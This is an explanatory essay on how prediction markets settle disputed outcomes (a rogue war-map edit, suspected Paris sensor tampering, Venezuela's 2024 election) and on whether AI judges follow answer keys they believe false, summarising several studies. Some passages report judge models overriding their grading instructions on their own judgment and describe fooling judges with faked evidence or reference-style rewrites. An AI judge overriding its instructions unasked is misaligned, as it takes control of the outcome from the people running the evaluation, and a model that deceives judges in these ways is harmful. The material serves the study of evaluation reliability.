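In November 2025 Russian forces were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Traders had put $1.3 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would take it by the middle of the month. Polymarket settles many bets on the war using an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, a capture seemed so unlikely that some traders stood to profit by 33,000%, which means they must have paid about 0.3 cents a share.

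On 15 November the map changed to show Russia in control of a key intersection in the town, although nothing else indicated a Russian advance there. The market paid out on Yes, and by the next morning the change was gone. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when Responsible Statecraft published its report.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), released on 17 November, the Institute for the Study of War called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved". It apologized and said that it had removed the edit before normal work began on the 16th and had not used it in any day's assessment. The statement didn't mention betting. A day later, the institute removed a map researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute has not confirmed this, and no public evidence shows that whoever made the edit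 had placed a bet.

The accounts differ on when the map was edited. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the false advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. Eastern Time) on 15 November. The institute dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern Time. If the contract expired at midnight Eastern Time on the 15th, an edit made a few minutes later shouldn't have counted under any reading of the rules.

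Some traders suspected earlier tampering too. On 29 October, shortly before another market resolved, the institute's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. This is weak evidence of tampering, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line, and the institute disowned only the Myrnohrad edit in its statement.

### Does a disowned edit count as the source's statement?

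An earlier Polymarket contract on Myrnohrad, which ran until the end of August 2025, had conflicting rules about whether the ISW map defined the outcome. As Struct displays the rules, the contract would have counted a named intersection as captured by Russia if "any part of the intersection is shaded red on the ISW map". By itself, this wording means the map defines the outcome. But the rules also excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", and a map that defines the outcome can't be wrong about it. If the November contract had the same terms, a judge could have followed them and still refused to count the edit.

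Without such a clause, the judge would have to decide whether the edit counted as the institute's statement. If a prankster gets into a school's website and posts that the school will close for snow, the school hasn't announced a closure, even though the notice is on its official page. The case is harder if the prankster is the secretary who normally posts such notices, because parents have no way to tell that this one is false. A parent who stays home from work has a fair complaint against the school. But most of the traders who profited from a 0.3-cent share don't, because they must have bought it before the map changed and so didn't rely on the edit.

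Letting publishers disown what they have published is risky, because a think tank could retract an honest assessment that was embarrassing or that had led losing traders to harass its staff. The judge therefore has to consider when the publisher withdrew the statement and what it stood to gain. The institute removed the edit within hours and had no apparent interest in the bet. It told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle wagers. That makes the disavowal credible, and the better view is that the edit was never the institute's statement.

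The disavowal came after the market paid out, so the judge couldn't have known about it. But the judge could have noticed that no other source reported the advance, and waited. Polymarket's usual two-hour challenge window is short for catching an edit made overnight, when the map's regular staff aren't at work.

The institute has since made it easier for a judge to wait for the final version. While staff are editing, a note on the map warns that it doesn't yet represent the institute's "canonical assessment for that day", and a second note replaces it once the changes are final. A rogue employee might be able to post the second note too, but the judge no longer has to guess whether a red area is a draft.

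### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket also runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, they depended on a weather station that Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, operates at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On 6 April the temperature there stayed around 18°C all afternoon, then jumped at about 7 p.m. and fell back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. It rose about 4°C in twelve minutes. On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and cooled to 16.9°C when it jumped to 21.9°C, again in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

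Some traders made large profits on those days. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that staked $735 on a high of 21°C on 6 April and won nearly $14,000. On 15 April another trader staked $119 and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The $119 was about 20 times the trader's usual stake, and the trader later deleted the account. The contracts for the two days drew a total of about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris.

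The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike on 15 April. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, was among those who alerted Météo-France. He told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees. He said weather stations are not built to resist deliberate interference.

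Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about interference with an automated data system, citing physical findings on one of its instruments but not naming a cause. The popular story about a hairdryer began as speculation among weather enthusiasts and traders, although Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes it to the agency in its headline. In the same article, Sébastien Brana of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, blames work on the station's shelter. Maintenance might explain one odd reading, but it is a poor explanation for two evening spikes nine days apart, each accompanied by a well-placed bet. Infoclimat also told CNN that it suspected a betting scam.

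The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, which had no licence to operate in France. It cited the weather bets as apparently rigged, but wrote only that somebody "may" have hacked the sensors, so tampering was strongly suspected but not publicly established.

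From 19 April, Polymarket used the station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, for future contracts. Mealha (2026) points out in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that Polymarket did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers, although it had suspended the resolution of other bets in the past.

### An accurate reading of the wrong thing

The Paris reading could be manipulated without anyone falsifying a number. If someone did hold a heater to the sensor, the air around it really was about 22°C, the thermometer measured it correctly, and Weather Underground, the weather site Polymarket relied on, copied the figure accurately. The contract for 6 April, which Struct reproduces, was based on the "highest temperature recorded" at the airport station, which, read literally, includes the spike.

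A reasonable reader of a contract about the temperature in Paris would take it to mean the temperature of the outdoor air. On that interpretation, a judge could exclude the spike in the station's data because of what the contract's words mean, without claiming a power to override the station. The judge also wouldn't have to find out who caused the spike, because neither a faulty sensor nor one heated with a hairdryer would be measuring the outdoor air temperature.

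The judge would then need another figure for the day, and the station's afternoon high on 15 April, 18.8°C, was still in the record. Leaving out twelve minutes of bad data and using the rest resembles what African Risk Capacity did for Malawi, when it replaced a false input and reran its model.

The contract left little time for corrections. It ignored any revision made after the data became final, and Météo-France's complaint became public about a week after the second spike. By August, Polymarket had changed the wording. Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* preserves the new rules, which count revisions until the first reading for the following day appears. The new wording is clearer, but a correction to a spike at 9:30 p.m. would still have to arrive within about two and a half hours.

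A judge that is allowed to exclude suspicious readings will also make mistakes. Collapsing thunderstorms occasionally cause a sudden rise in temperature and a drop in humidity at night, and someone who bet on a warm evening may have been lucky or skilled. Readings from nearby stations help to distinguish unusual weather from the effect of a heater, but they could also miss a very local weather event.

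### The Venezuelan election

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. The National Electoral Council, aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared him the winner with about 51% of the vote to 44% for Edmundo González, according to GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?*. Polymarket traders eventually bet about $6.1 million on the result.

The rules, reproduced in the blog post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, named "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice." The drafter apparently expected the two sources to agree.

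Venezuela's electoral council published no tally sheets to support its figures, and its website went down, which the government blamed on a cyberattack. The opposition said it had more than 83% of the sheets and that they gave González over 7 million votes. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, reports that the head of the Carter Center's observation mission, which the council had invited, also considered González the winner. On 1 August the US government recognized González as the winner, while Brazil, Mexico and Colombia asked only for detailed tallies, according to GZERO Media's *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election*.

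The price of Maduro shares rose to 95% after the official announcement, then fell as the evidence against the announcement grew. On 5 August UMA's token holders ruled for González, and the Maduro shares became worthless.

The case for Maduro rests on the word "primary". If official information ranks first and the council has issued some, the judge has no reason to turn to news reports. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* leans toward this reading but doesn't consider the wording clear. Metaculus had a question that named the council's official results "or other credible sources", and resolved it to Maduro. Maduro traded at 75–80% around the vote even though exit polls pointed to González, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous article on the dispute. Many buyers were presumably betting that the council would declare Maduro the winner regardless of how people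 voted.

González's supporters could rely on the contract's wording that a consensus would "also suffice", which implies that a consensus was enough by itself, even when official information was available. They could also point out that the contract paid Yes "if Nicolás Maduro wins", not if the council announced that he had won. And a total without tally sheets gives little "information" when anyone can check the other side's sheets one by one.

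The second argument is incomplete, because credible reporters broadly agreed that the official result was doubtful, but not that González had won. Rekt went too far in writing that the ruling went against "global consensus". It cited several governments' congratulations to Maduro, which are diplomacy and not reporting on a vote count. Still, the voters ruled only eight days after the election, though the rules allowed them to wait until 31 December for a result.

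Both readings are reasonable, and the ruling for González was defensible because the rules gave the voters a second source, so they didn't have to claim a general power to disregard official results. On the rival site Manifold, one contract resolved to whoever the council declared the winner. A market with that rule would have had to pay out on Maduro.

Polymarket was already using another kind of resolution rule in 2024. Its US presidential market that year required the Associated Press, Fox and NBC to call the race for the same candidate (Fortune, 2024). Yet a later Polymarket contract, Struct's *Venezuela election scheduled by December 31, 2026?*, again pairs official information as the primary source with a consensus of credible reporting.

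### Who can correct the source

The judge faces a different question in each dispute. With the Myrnohrad map, it must ask whether the institute made the statement at all. The Paris station did record the temperature, so the judge must ask whether the reading describes the weather. In Venezuela, the council made its announcement deliberately and stood by it, so the judge must ask whether the council was honest.

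The judge can ask the institute about a strange patch of red, or Météo-France about a strange reading, and expect an honest answer. But the electoral council would only repeat its announcement, so the judge needs evidence from people the council doesn't control. Some of them, like the opposition, have their own stake in the answer.

Traders can also often see in advance that a source has a motive to misreport. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* quotes a UN finding that Venezuela's 2018 election had not met minimal conditions for a free and credible vote. Someone who bought Maduro shares with this in mind was accounting for a foreseeable risk, much like sargallot in the shutdown market. People who bet on the weather in Paris had no comparable reason to expect tampering with a hairdryer. So a known bias is a weaker reason for departing from a source than a secret intervention,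 provided the rules clearly make that source decisive. The courts' exception for fraud by the person named in a contract doesn't depend on whether the fraud was foreseeable.

### Why relying on one source rewards tampering

People were interfering with weather bets long before Polymarket. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), by the historian Jamie Pietruska, recounts an 1871 newspaper report that speculators on rainfall sometimes stopped up the pipes used to measure it. In the 1920s, when American gambling syndicates took bets on the official temperature, gamblers offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis they also altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers.

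If a judge always follows one source, changing that source has the same effect on the ruling as changing the facts, and is usually much easier. Someone with a password can colour an intersection red on a map without the army it would take to capture Myrnohrad.

Shares in an outcome are cheapest when everyone can see that it isn't going to happen, so falsifying the source pays best when the truth is most evident. The trader who staked $119 on 15 April got back about $21,500 including the stake, or roughly 181 times the money. There is no public proof that this trader touched the sensor, but a tamperer could gain as much. Suppose a judge caught nine such frauds in ten, and the tamperer lost the stake each time. Ten attempts would cost $1,190, and the one that succeeded would still pay $21,500. The judge would have to catch about 180 attempts in 181 before the bets alone stopped being profitable.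 Preventing tampering therefore also depends heavily on the fear of prison, limits on the size of bets and sources that are harder to alter.

People outside the market also bear some of the harm. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the readings from Charles de Gaulle for takeoffs and landings, and Hallali warned that an error in them could be dangerous. The institute produces its maps for policymakers, the military and the press. Neither the institute nor the organization that provides the readings had agreed to protect its work from bettors.

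### Discretion moves the pressure to the judge

Allowing the judge to disregard a doctored source reduces the reward for doctoring it. One objection is that gamblers will then try to influence the judge instead. Andrew Hall argues in an essay for a16z crypto that when large sums depend on an ambiguous event, every way of settling it becomes a target. He especially criticises letting large holders of UMA's token rule on contracts they have bet on, because even a fair vote then looks suspect. Traders made this complaint after the Venezuelan ruling. Rekt repeats rumours that voters coordinated and that wealthy traders bought cheap González shares during the dispute, but offers no proof of either.

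Hall expects a language model to do better because it owns no tokens and nobody can bribe it. But a model that may override its source has to look for evidence that the source is wrong, and people can fake that evidence. Suppose the temperature in Paris really does reach 22°C one evening. Traders who bet on 18°C then have a motive to post faked readings from nearby gardens, or a photograph of a man with a hairdryer. They can't change the thermometer's record afterwards, but they may be able to persuade the model that someone tampered with the thermometer. Reporters also come under pressure. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

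Hall proposes having the model consult several independent sources, so that an attacker has to corrupt more than one. This would have worked well in Paris, where heating every thermometer in the region would have been impractical. It works less well where one organization supplies information that all the others repeat, because ten newspapers that copy the same war map provide no more evidence than the map alone.

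People also have less reason to pressure a judge whose discretion is narrow. After the tampering in St. Louis, the Weather Bureau asked newspapers to reject any report with erasures on it. An editor who followed that rule didn't have to estimate the temperature or decide which gambler was lying, so there was little point in lobbying him. An AI judge that waits for the institute's final note before reading the map is in much the same position. This kind of check would not have exposed the Venezuelan result, because the announcement was authentic and deliberate.

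## Do AI judges follow a reference answer they believe is wrong?

In the geography quiz, the key lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the grader knows the capital is Canberra. Researchers have recreated this conflict thousands of times by giving language models false answer keys. Most of the models often departed from a false key, while GPT-5 nearly always followed it. In other experiments, judges showed the opposite fault, relying so heavily on a correct reference that they rejected good answers.

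### Testing judges with false keys

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, used thirteen language models as graders. They drew about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA, which test general knowledge, and SciQ, which tests science. Another 452 came from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question they prepared a false key to go with the original one, and a full-sentence answer to match each key. If they had used the quiz question, each model would have graded four combinations:

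- The key lists Canberra and the student wrote Canberra. The expected verdict is "correct".
- The key lists Canberra and the student wrote Sydney. The expected verdict is "incorrect".
- The key lists Sydney and the student wrote Canberra. The expected verdict is "incorrect".
- The key lists Sydney and the student wrote Sydney. The expected verdict is "correct".

The expected verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference answer, so a judge loses points if it marks Canberra correct when the reference answer is Sydney.

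The researchers made most of their false keys in one of two ways. For a random swap, they replaced the original answer with one of the same type from another question in the dataset. One such key gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 invented a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers, where the original answer was volcanoes. The researchers tried to keep only false keys that contradicted what the judges believed.

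They then compared each judge's accuracy with the two sets of keys. Accuracy with false keys is the average of two figures: how often the judge rejects the true answer, and how often it accepts the answer that repeats the false key. On SciQ with random swaps, the model Qwen-3-30B did the first 83.9% of the time and the second only 14.7% of the time. Its accuracy with the original keys was 98.6%. The calculation is:

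- Accuracy with false keys = (83.9 + 14.7) ÷ 2 = 49.3%
- Gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with false keys = 98.6 − 49.3 = 49.3 points

A gap of zero means the judge grades equally accurately with either key. On the same test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and that of a Qwen-3-30B version trained to reason before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

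### Rejecting both answers

A judge that always followed the key would score 100% with false keys, and one that always followed the facts would score 0%. A score near 50% could mean several things, so it helps to look at the two kinds of answer separately. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge | Rejected the true answer, as the key required | Accepted the answer repeating the false key, as the key required |
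|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

When the key was false, GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the true answers, so it was not simply replacing the key with the truth. It also rejected most answers that repeated the key. In effect, it required an answer to match the key and be true, which is impossible when the key is false. If it graded the quiz this way, no student would get the mark, whether they wrote Canberra or Sydney, and it would be following neither the teacher's literal instruction nor her intent.

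The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B made the opposite mistake and usually accepted both the true and the false answer. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to overriding the key. It accepted most of the true answers, but also nearly half of the false ones. A teacher told only that a grader "ignores false keys" would not know which of these results to expect.

Plausible false keys reduced accuracy less than random ones did. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible keys and to 49.8% with random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that an absurd key conflicts more sharply with the judge model's stored knowledge. Some weaker judges also accepted plausible wrong answers when the key was right. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than half of them on SciQ, so false keys can't explain all of its errors.

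### Size didn't help, but reasoning often did

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable models and call it a fundamental limitation of AI judges. Their results support a narrower claim about model size. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the gap for random swaps on SciQ grew from 42.3 points for the smallest model to 49.3 for the middle one and 57.6 for the largest. A larger model may know the science better and so have more reason to reject the reference answer.

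Reasoning models generally did better. Qwen-3-30B's gap on that test was 49.3 points, but its reasoning version's was 13.8. Qwen-3-4B's gap fell only from 44.3 points to 40.0 with reasoning, so reasoning may help only when the model is also large enough. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on every dataset, while GPT-4.1's was 41.1 on SciQ. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning alone made the difference, but GPT-5's results do show that a capable model can follow a false key almost every time.

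### Why judges depart from the key

The researchers propose that judges rely on their parametric knowledge (what they learned in training) when it conflicts with the reference answer. Several of their tests support this explanation.

- Changing facts. FreshQA labels each question by how often its answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones, presumably because judges are less sure of facts that change quickly.
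- Famous names. The researchers replaced the name of a person in the key with either a very well-known name or an obscure one. Judges departed from the key more often when the false name was famous. For example, a model knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be confident that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but it may know nothing about an obscure actor.
- The judge's own answer. The researchers found questions on which a judge disagreed with the original key, then used the judge's answer as the new key. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared.

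The first result is reassuring, because a judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date on facts that change. But even a fact that seems stable can change, as the name of Kazakhstan's capital did.

The last result shows that swapping a key doesn't confuse judges by itself, but it is weaker evidence that judges depart from a key because of their beliefs. On those questions, the original key contradicted the judge's belief and the new one agreed with it. If beliefs always overrode keys, the judge should have done worse with the original key, but it did about equally well with both. It may have held these beliefs weakly. GPT-4o, for example, answered "secularism" to a question whose key was "separationism", and a grader could easily accept either word.

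### Can a better prompt fix it?

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. In the direct prompt, they warned GPT-4o that the key might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade by the key alone. In another, they included examples of answers graded correctly against swapped keys. In the third, they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, and in the fourth, they repeated this reasoning several times and took the majority verdict. The table gives the gap in points, so lower numbers mean GPT-4o followed false keys more consistently.

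| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The direct instruction reduced the gap in every test but never eliminated it. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets, but made things worse with random swaps on every dataset except PopQA.

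To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had followed the false key when grading without reasoning, but not when asked to reason. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to overrule the key. In the *Jungle Book* case, it noted that the answer repeated the key's wrong name and that the right name was Shere Khan, then marked the answer incorrect.

Reasoning hurt GPT-4o, which is puzzling because models trained to reason did so well. Perhaps writing out reasons can help any model detect that the reference answer is false, but only models with the right training still follow the instruction to use it. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they tried these prompts only on GPT-4o, so a newer model might respond differently.

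The wording of the basic grading instructions also affected the gap. With a prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ rose to 74.3 points. Anyone who needs a judge to follow a key should test their exact prompt with some false keys.

Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict requires following the reference answer over their own beliefs. This could well make judges follow the reference answer more often, but whether that would be an improvement depends on what the reference answer is for.

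### Obedience and good judgment

The study counts a judge as accurate when it follows a false reference answer, so it assumes that a judge should do so. The researchers defend this by saying that the judge's job is to follow its instructions and assess answers against the reference. They add that facts change and that some datasets deliberately use answers that aren't true in the real world.

This defence works well for some tests. If a reading exercise contains a story in which Sydney is Australia's capital, and the question asks for the capital in the story, then Sydney is the right answer and a grader that insists on Canberra has misunderstood the task. But a science quiz usually asks about the real world, and its reference answer is only evidence of the correct one. GPT-5's 95.3% on SciQ means that it nearly always marked scientifically correct answers wrong. The study measures whether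 judges follow the reference answer, which isn't the same as whether they grade well.

Some of the random swaps are also obvious clerical errors. An answer key that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy arguably meets the English courts' test of a clear mistake with a clear correction, so a human grader who replaced it with Shere Khan would have a good defence. That defence would not apply to GPT-4o, because it usually rejected the true answer too.

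The standard prompt called the key the "gold target" and defined an incorrect answer as one that contradicts it. Taken literally, this favoured the key, but the prompt gave no instructions for when the key looked wrong. The judge also had no way to report a suspected error. It could return only "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and the last was for answers that didn't address the question.

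Whether a judge follows the source is still worth measuring, because some tasks require it to do so even when it disagrees. Examples include grading an exam whose answer key is final and settling a prediction market on what a status page will show.

Judges also depart from a reference when nobody is testing for it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a check of 30 verdicts from its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" According to the reference, it asked who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model under test instead answered that the boy and girl have no names, and the judge accepted this. The researchers counted the verdict as an error because it ignored the reference, but admitted that the answer was hard to fault. The judge's reading of the question was probably better than the one in the reference.

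*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) includes a less clear case. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes." The model under test had read a passage full of absurd advice, such as applying motor oil to the tooth, and repeated it. GPT-4o, the judge, was supposed to check only whether the answer agreed with the reference, but it marked the answer incorrect because the advice was false and could be harmful. That verdict was wrong for researchers studying whether models can report what a passage says, but it would be right for a company testing a medical chatbot. A judge can't determine from the instruction alone which of these purposes its verdict will serve.

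In a small check of 50 examples, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less often than two humans agreed with each other. The scores were 0.79 and 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### When judges defer too much

A judge can also make mistakes by relying too heavily on an accurate reference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in summaries of news articles. When given the original article to check against, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they also gave it a good summary written by a person, that figure rose to 70%. The judge found slightly more of the real errors, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad sentences a judge flags and the share of good sentences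 it leaves alone, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The probable reason is that the judge treated the human summary as if it included every true detail, when two good summaries of one article can include different ones. The judge tended to treat a detail as unsupported if the human summary left it out, even though the article confirmed it.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for evidence, so a judge that has the summaries and the article may just compare the summaries. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, other kinds of AI judge could behave the same way. In the Eastport market, a judge with both the status page and hours of traffic footage might rely on the page mainly because it is quicker to read.

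References help most when a question has a single right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that a small judge called Kev-4B reached 88% accuracy with a reference on JudgeBench, a set of tests for AI judges. But on a test of whether answers followed precise instructions, it was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Many different answers can satisfy an instruction such as "write three sentences without using the letter e", so comparing an answer with just one of them is a poor way to judge it.

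An incomplete reference causes similar mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that relied on reference answers were too strict in 66 of 624 verdicts and too lenient in 5, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions in Korean, tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a short official one. So although answers that match the key are usually right, those that don't may be worth checking again.

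An incomplete reference can also make a judge too lenient. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that fragmentary references had let a judge accept partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Completing the references changed each model's score by at most 2.8 points. The change might have been larger if the judge had not also had access to the full accepted answer.

### Making a bad answer resemble the reference

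If a judge trusts a reference too much, someone can exploit that trust by copying the reference's style. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which one was better and had a model rewrite the worse one to resemble a reference. They then compared judges with and without that reference.

On the original pairs, the reference usually helped. For example, it raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3 from 69.2% to 74.0%. On the rewritten pairs, it lowered the accuracy of all six judges. Most of the losses were small, such as DeepSeek-V3's fall from 59.7% to 58.1%. The largest was for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which fell from 64.3% to 59.8%.

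The researchers found bigger effects in mathematics. They gave judges flawed solutions to olympiad problems, along with the official solutions, and asked them to locate the errors. They then rewrote the flawed solutions in the official style, with more phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be". GPT-4o-mini missed 55% of the errors it had previously located, compared with 8% when the solutions were left unchanged. A student who doesn't know the answer could also hide errors by writing in this style.

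Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to this kind of bias. Reasoning models did better in the false-key experiment because it rewarded following the reference, whereas Li and colleagues' test penalized being misled by it. A judge that gives the reference great weight does well on the first test and badly on the second. Reasoning models weren't always more vulnerable, though. When the researchers changed only the style of the mathematical solutions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B missed 27% of the errors, while Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model, missed 40%.

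### Newer models

Newer models can still make both kinds of mistake. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 passages that either agreed with or contradicted what it believed. When they told it to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible passages than for ones it agreed with, so it was still relying on its own knowledge. When they told it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages it agreed with, 71.8% with implausible ones, and 33.7% with plausible ones that contradicted its beliefs.

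GPT-5.2 therefore had trouble following instructions in either direction, and sources that sounded reasonable misled it most easily. The researchers suspect that stronger models could be more biased as judges than weaker ones. But they tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not on grading, and GPT-5's results with false keys suggest the opposite.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller problem when AI judges scored an agent's choice of software tools. It compared the judges' scores with those of a program that had the correct sequence of tools. When the judges could see that sequence too, GPT-5.4's agreement with the program fell by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 3.9. The researchers suspect that these judges relied too heavily on the sequence. The judges may instead have been stricter than the program about partly correct work, since they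 could award only 0, half or full marks. Asking judges to reason step by step changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, follows a correct answer key almost perfectly. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had it grade 4,530 answers to questions about experimental solar cells. The researchers had calculated the right answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time with the key and 84.9% without it. About 80% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored only about five percentage points lower than Opus 5.5 did without the key.

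All of these keys were correct, so the experiment doesn't show what Opus 5.5 would do with a false one. The questions are also harder to answer from memory than the Canberra example. Almost any model knows the capital of Australia, but none can be expected to remember the median efficiency of hundreds of solar cells. If the key gave a slightly wrong median, Opus 5.5 would probably follow it because it would have no way of noticing the mistake.

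## When judge and source disagree, which is more likely to be right?

A judge that notices a conflict with its source still has to work out whether the mistake is its own. On a yes-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, and which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes.

Let e be the share of questions the source gets wrong, and j the share the judge gets wrong when it works out the answer for itself. Assume that the errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to err on questions where the source has erred. The two can disagree in two ways:

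- The source is wrong and the judge is right, with probability e(1 − j).
- The source is right and the judge is wrong, with probability (1 − e)j.

The chance that a disagreement is the source's fault is its share of the total:

Probability that the source is wrong = e(1 − j) / [e(1 − j) + (1 − e)j]

Suppose a source is wrong 2% of the time and a judge 10% of the time, and both answer the same 10,000 questions. The source gets 200 wrong, and the judge gets 180 of those right. The source gets 9,800 right, and the judge gets 980 of those wrong. They disagree 1,160 times, and the source is wrong in 180 of these cases, or about 16%. If the judge overrode the source every time they disagreed, it would correct 180 mistakes and introduce 980.

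If the judge is wrong 0.5% of the time, it catches 199 of the source's 200 mistakes and makes 49 of its own on the questions the source gets right. The source is therefore wrong in about 80% of their disagreements. The table gives this percentage for other error rates.

| | Judge wrong 0.5% of the time | Judge wrong 2% | Judge wrong 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source wrong 0.5% of the time | 50% | 20% | 4% |
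| Source wrong 2% | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| Source wrong 10% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| Source wrong 30% | 99% | 95% | 79% |

When the two disagree, the source is more likely to be wrong only if its error rate, e, is larger than the judge's, j. We therefore need to compare the judge's accuracy with the source's. Even a judge that is right 98% of the time will be wrong in about four out of five overrides if its source is right 99.5% of the time.

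A disagreement is still a good reason to check again. In the first example, it raised the chance of a faulty source from 2% to 16%. It would have left the chance at 2% only if the judge guessed at random, with j at 50%.

The formula applies only to evidential sources. For a defining source, e is zero, so the formula gives zero however good the judge is. The formula also assumes only two possible answers. If the answer key lists Sydney as Australia's capital and the judge believes it is Melbourne, both are wrong. A judge can therefore show that a source is faulty and still have the wrong answer.

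### When one mistake costs more than the other

Let p be the probability that the source is wrong, F the harm of following a wrong source and O the harm of overriding a correct one. Following the source does pF of harm on average, and overriding it does (1 − p)O. Overriding is therefore better when:

p > O / (O + F)

If wrongly overriding the source and wrongly deferring to it are equally bad, the judge should override when p, the probability that the source is wrong given that they disagree, exceeds 50%. If a wrong override is four times as bad, p must exceed 80%. Against a source that is wrong 2% of the time, a judge that errs 0.5% of the time barely meets that threshold. If a wrong override is ten times as bad, p must exceed 91%, and against the same source the judge could err no more than about 0.2% of the time.

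In a prediction market, the harm from wrongly overriding the source (O) is probably larger than the harm from wrongly following it (F). Both mistakes pay the wrong people, but a wrong override also penalizes traders who relied on the published rules and makes the next market harder to price. In the geography quiz, the two harms are closer in size, since either mistake denies some students a mark they earned.

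Escalation involves the trouble of asking someone, and it is the best choice when that trouble is less than both pF and (1 − p)O. The teacher has to check a doubtful entry only once to correct it for the whole class, so asking her can be worthwhile even when p is low.

### How often answer keys are wrong

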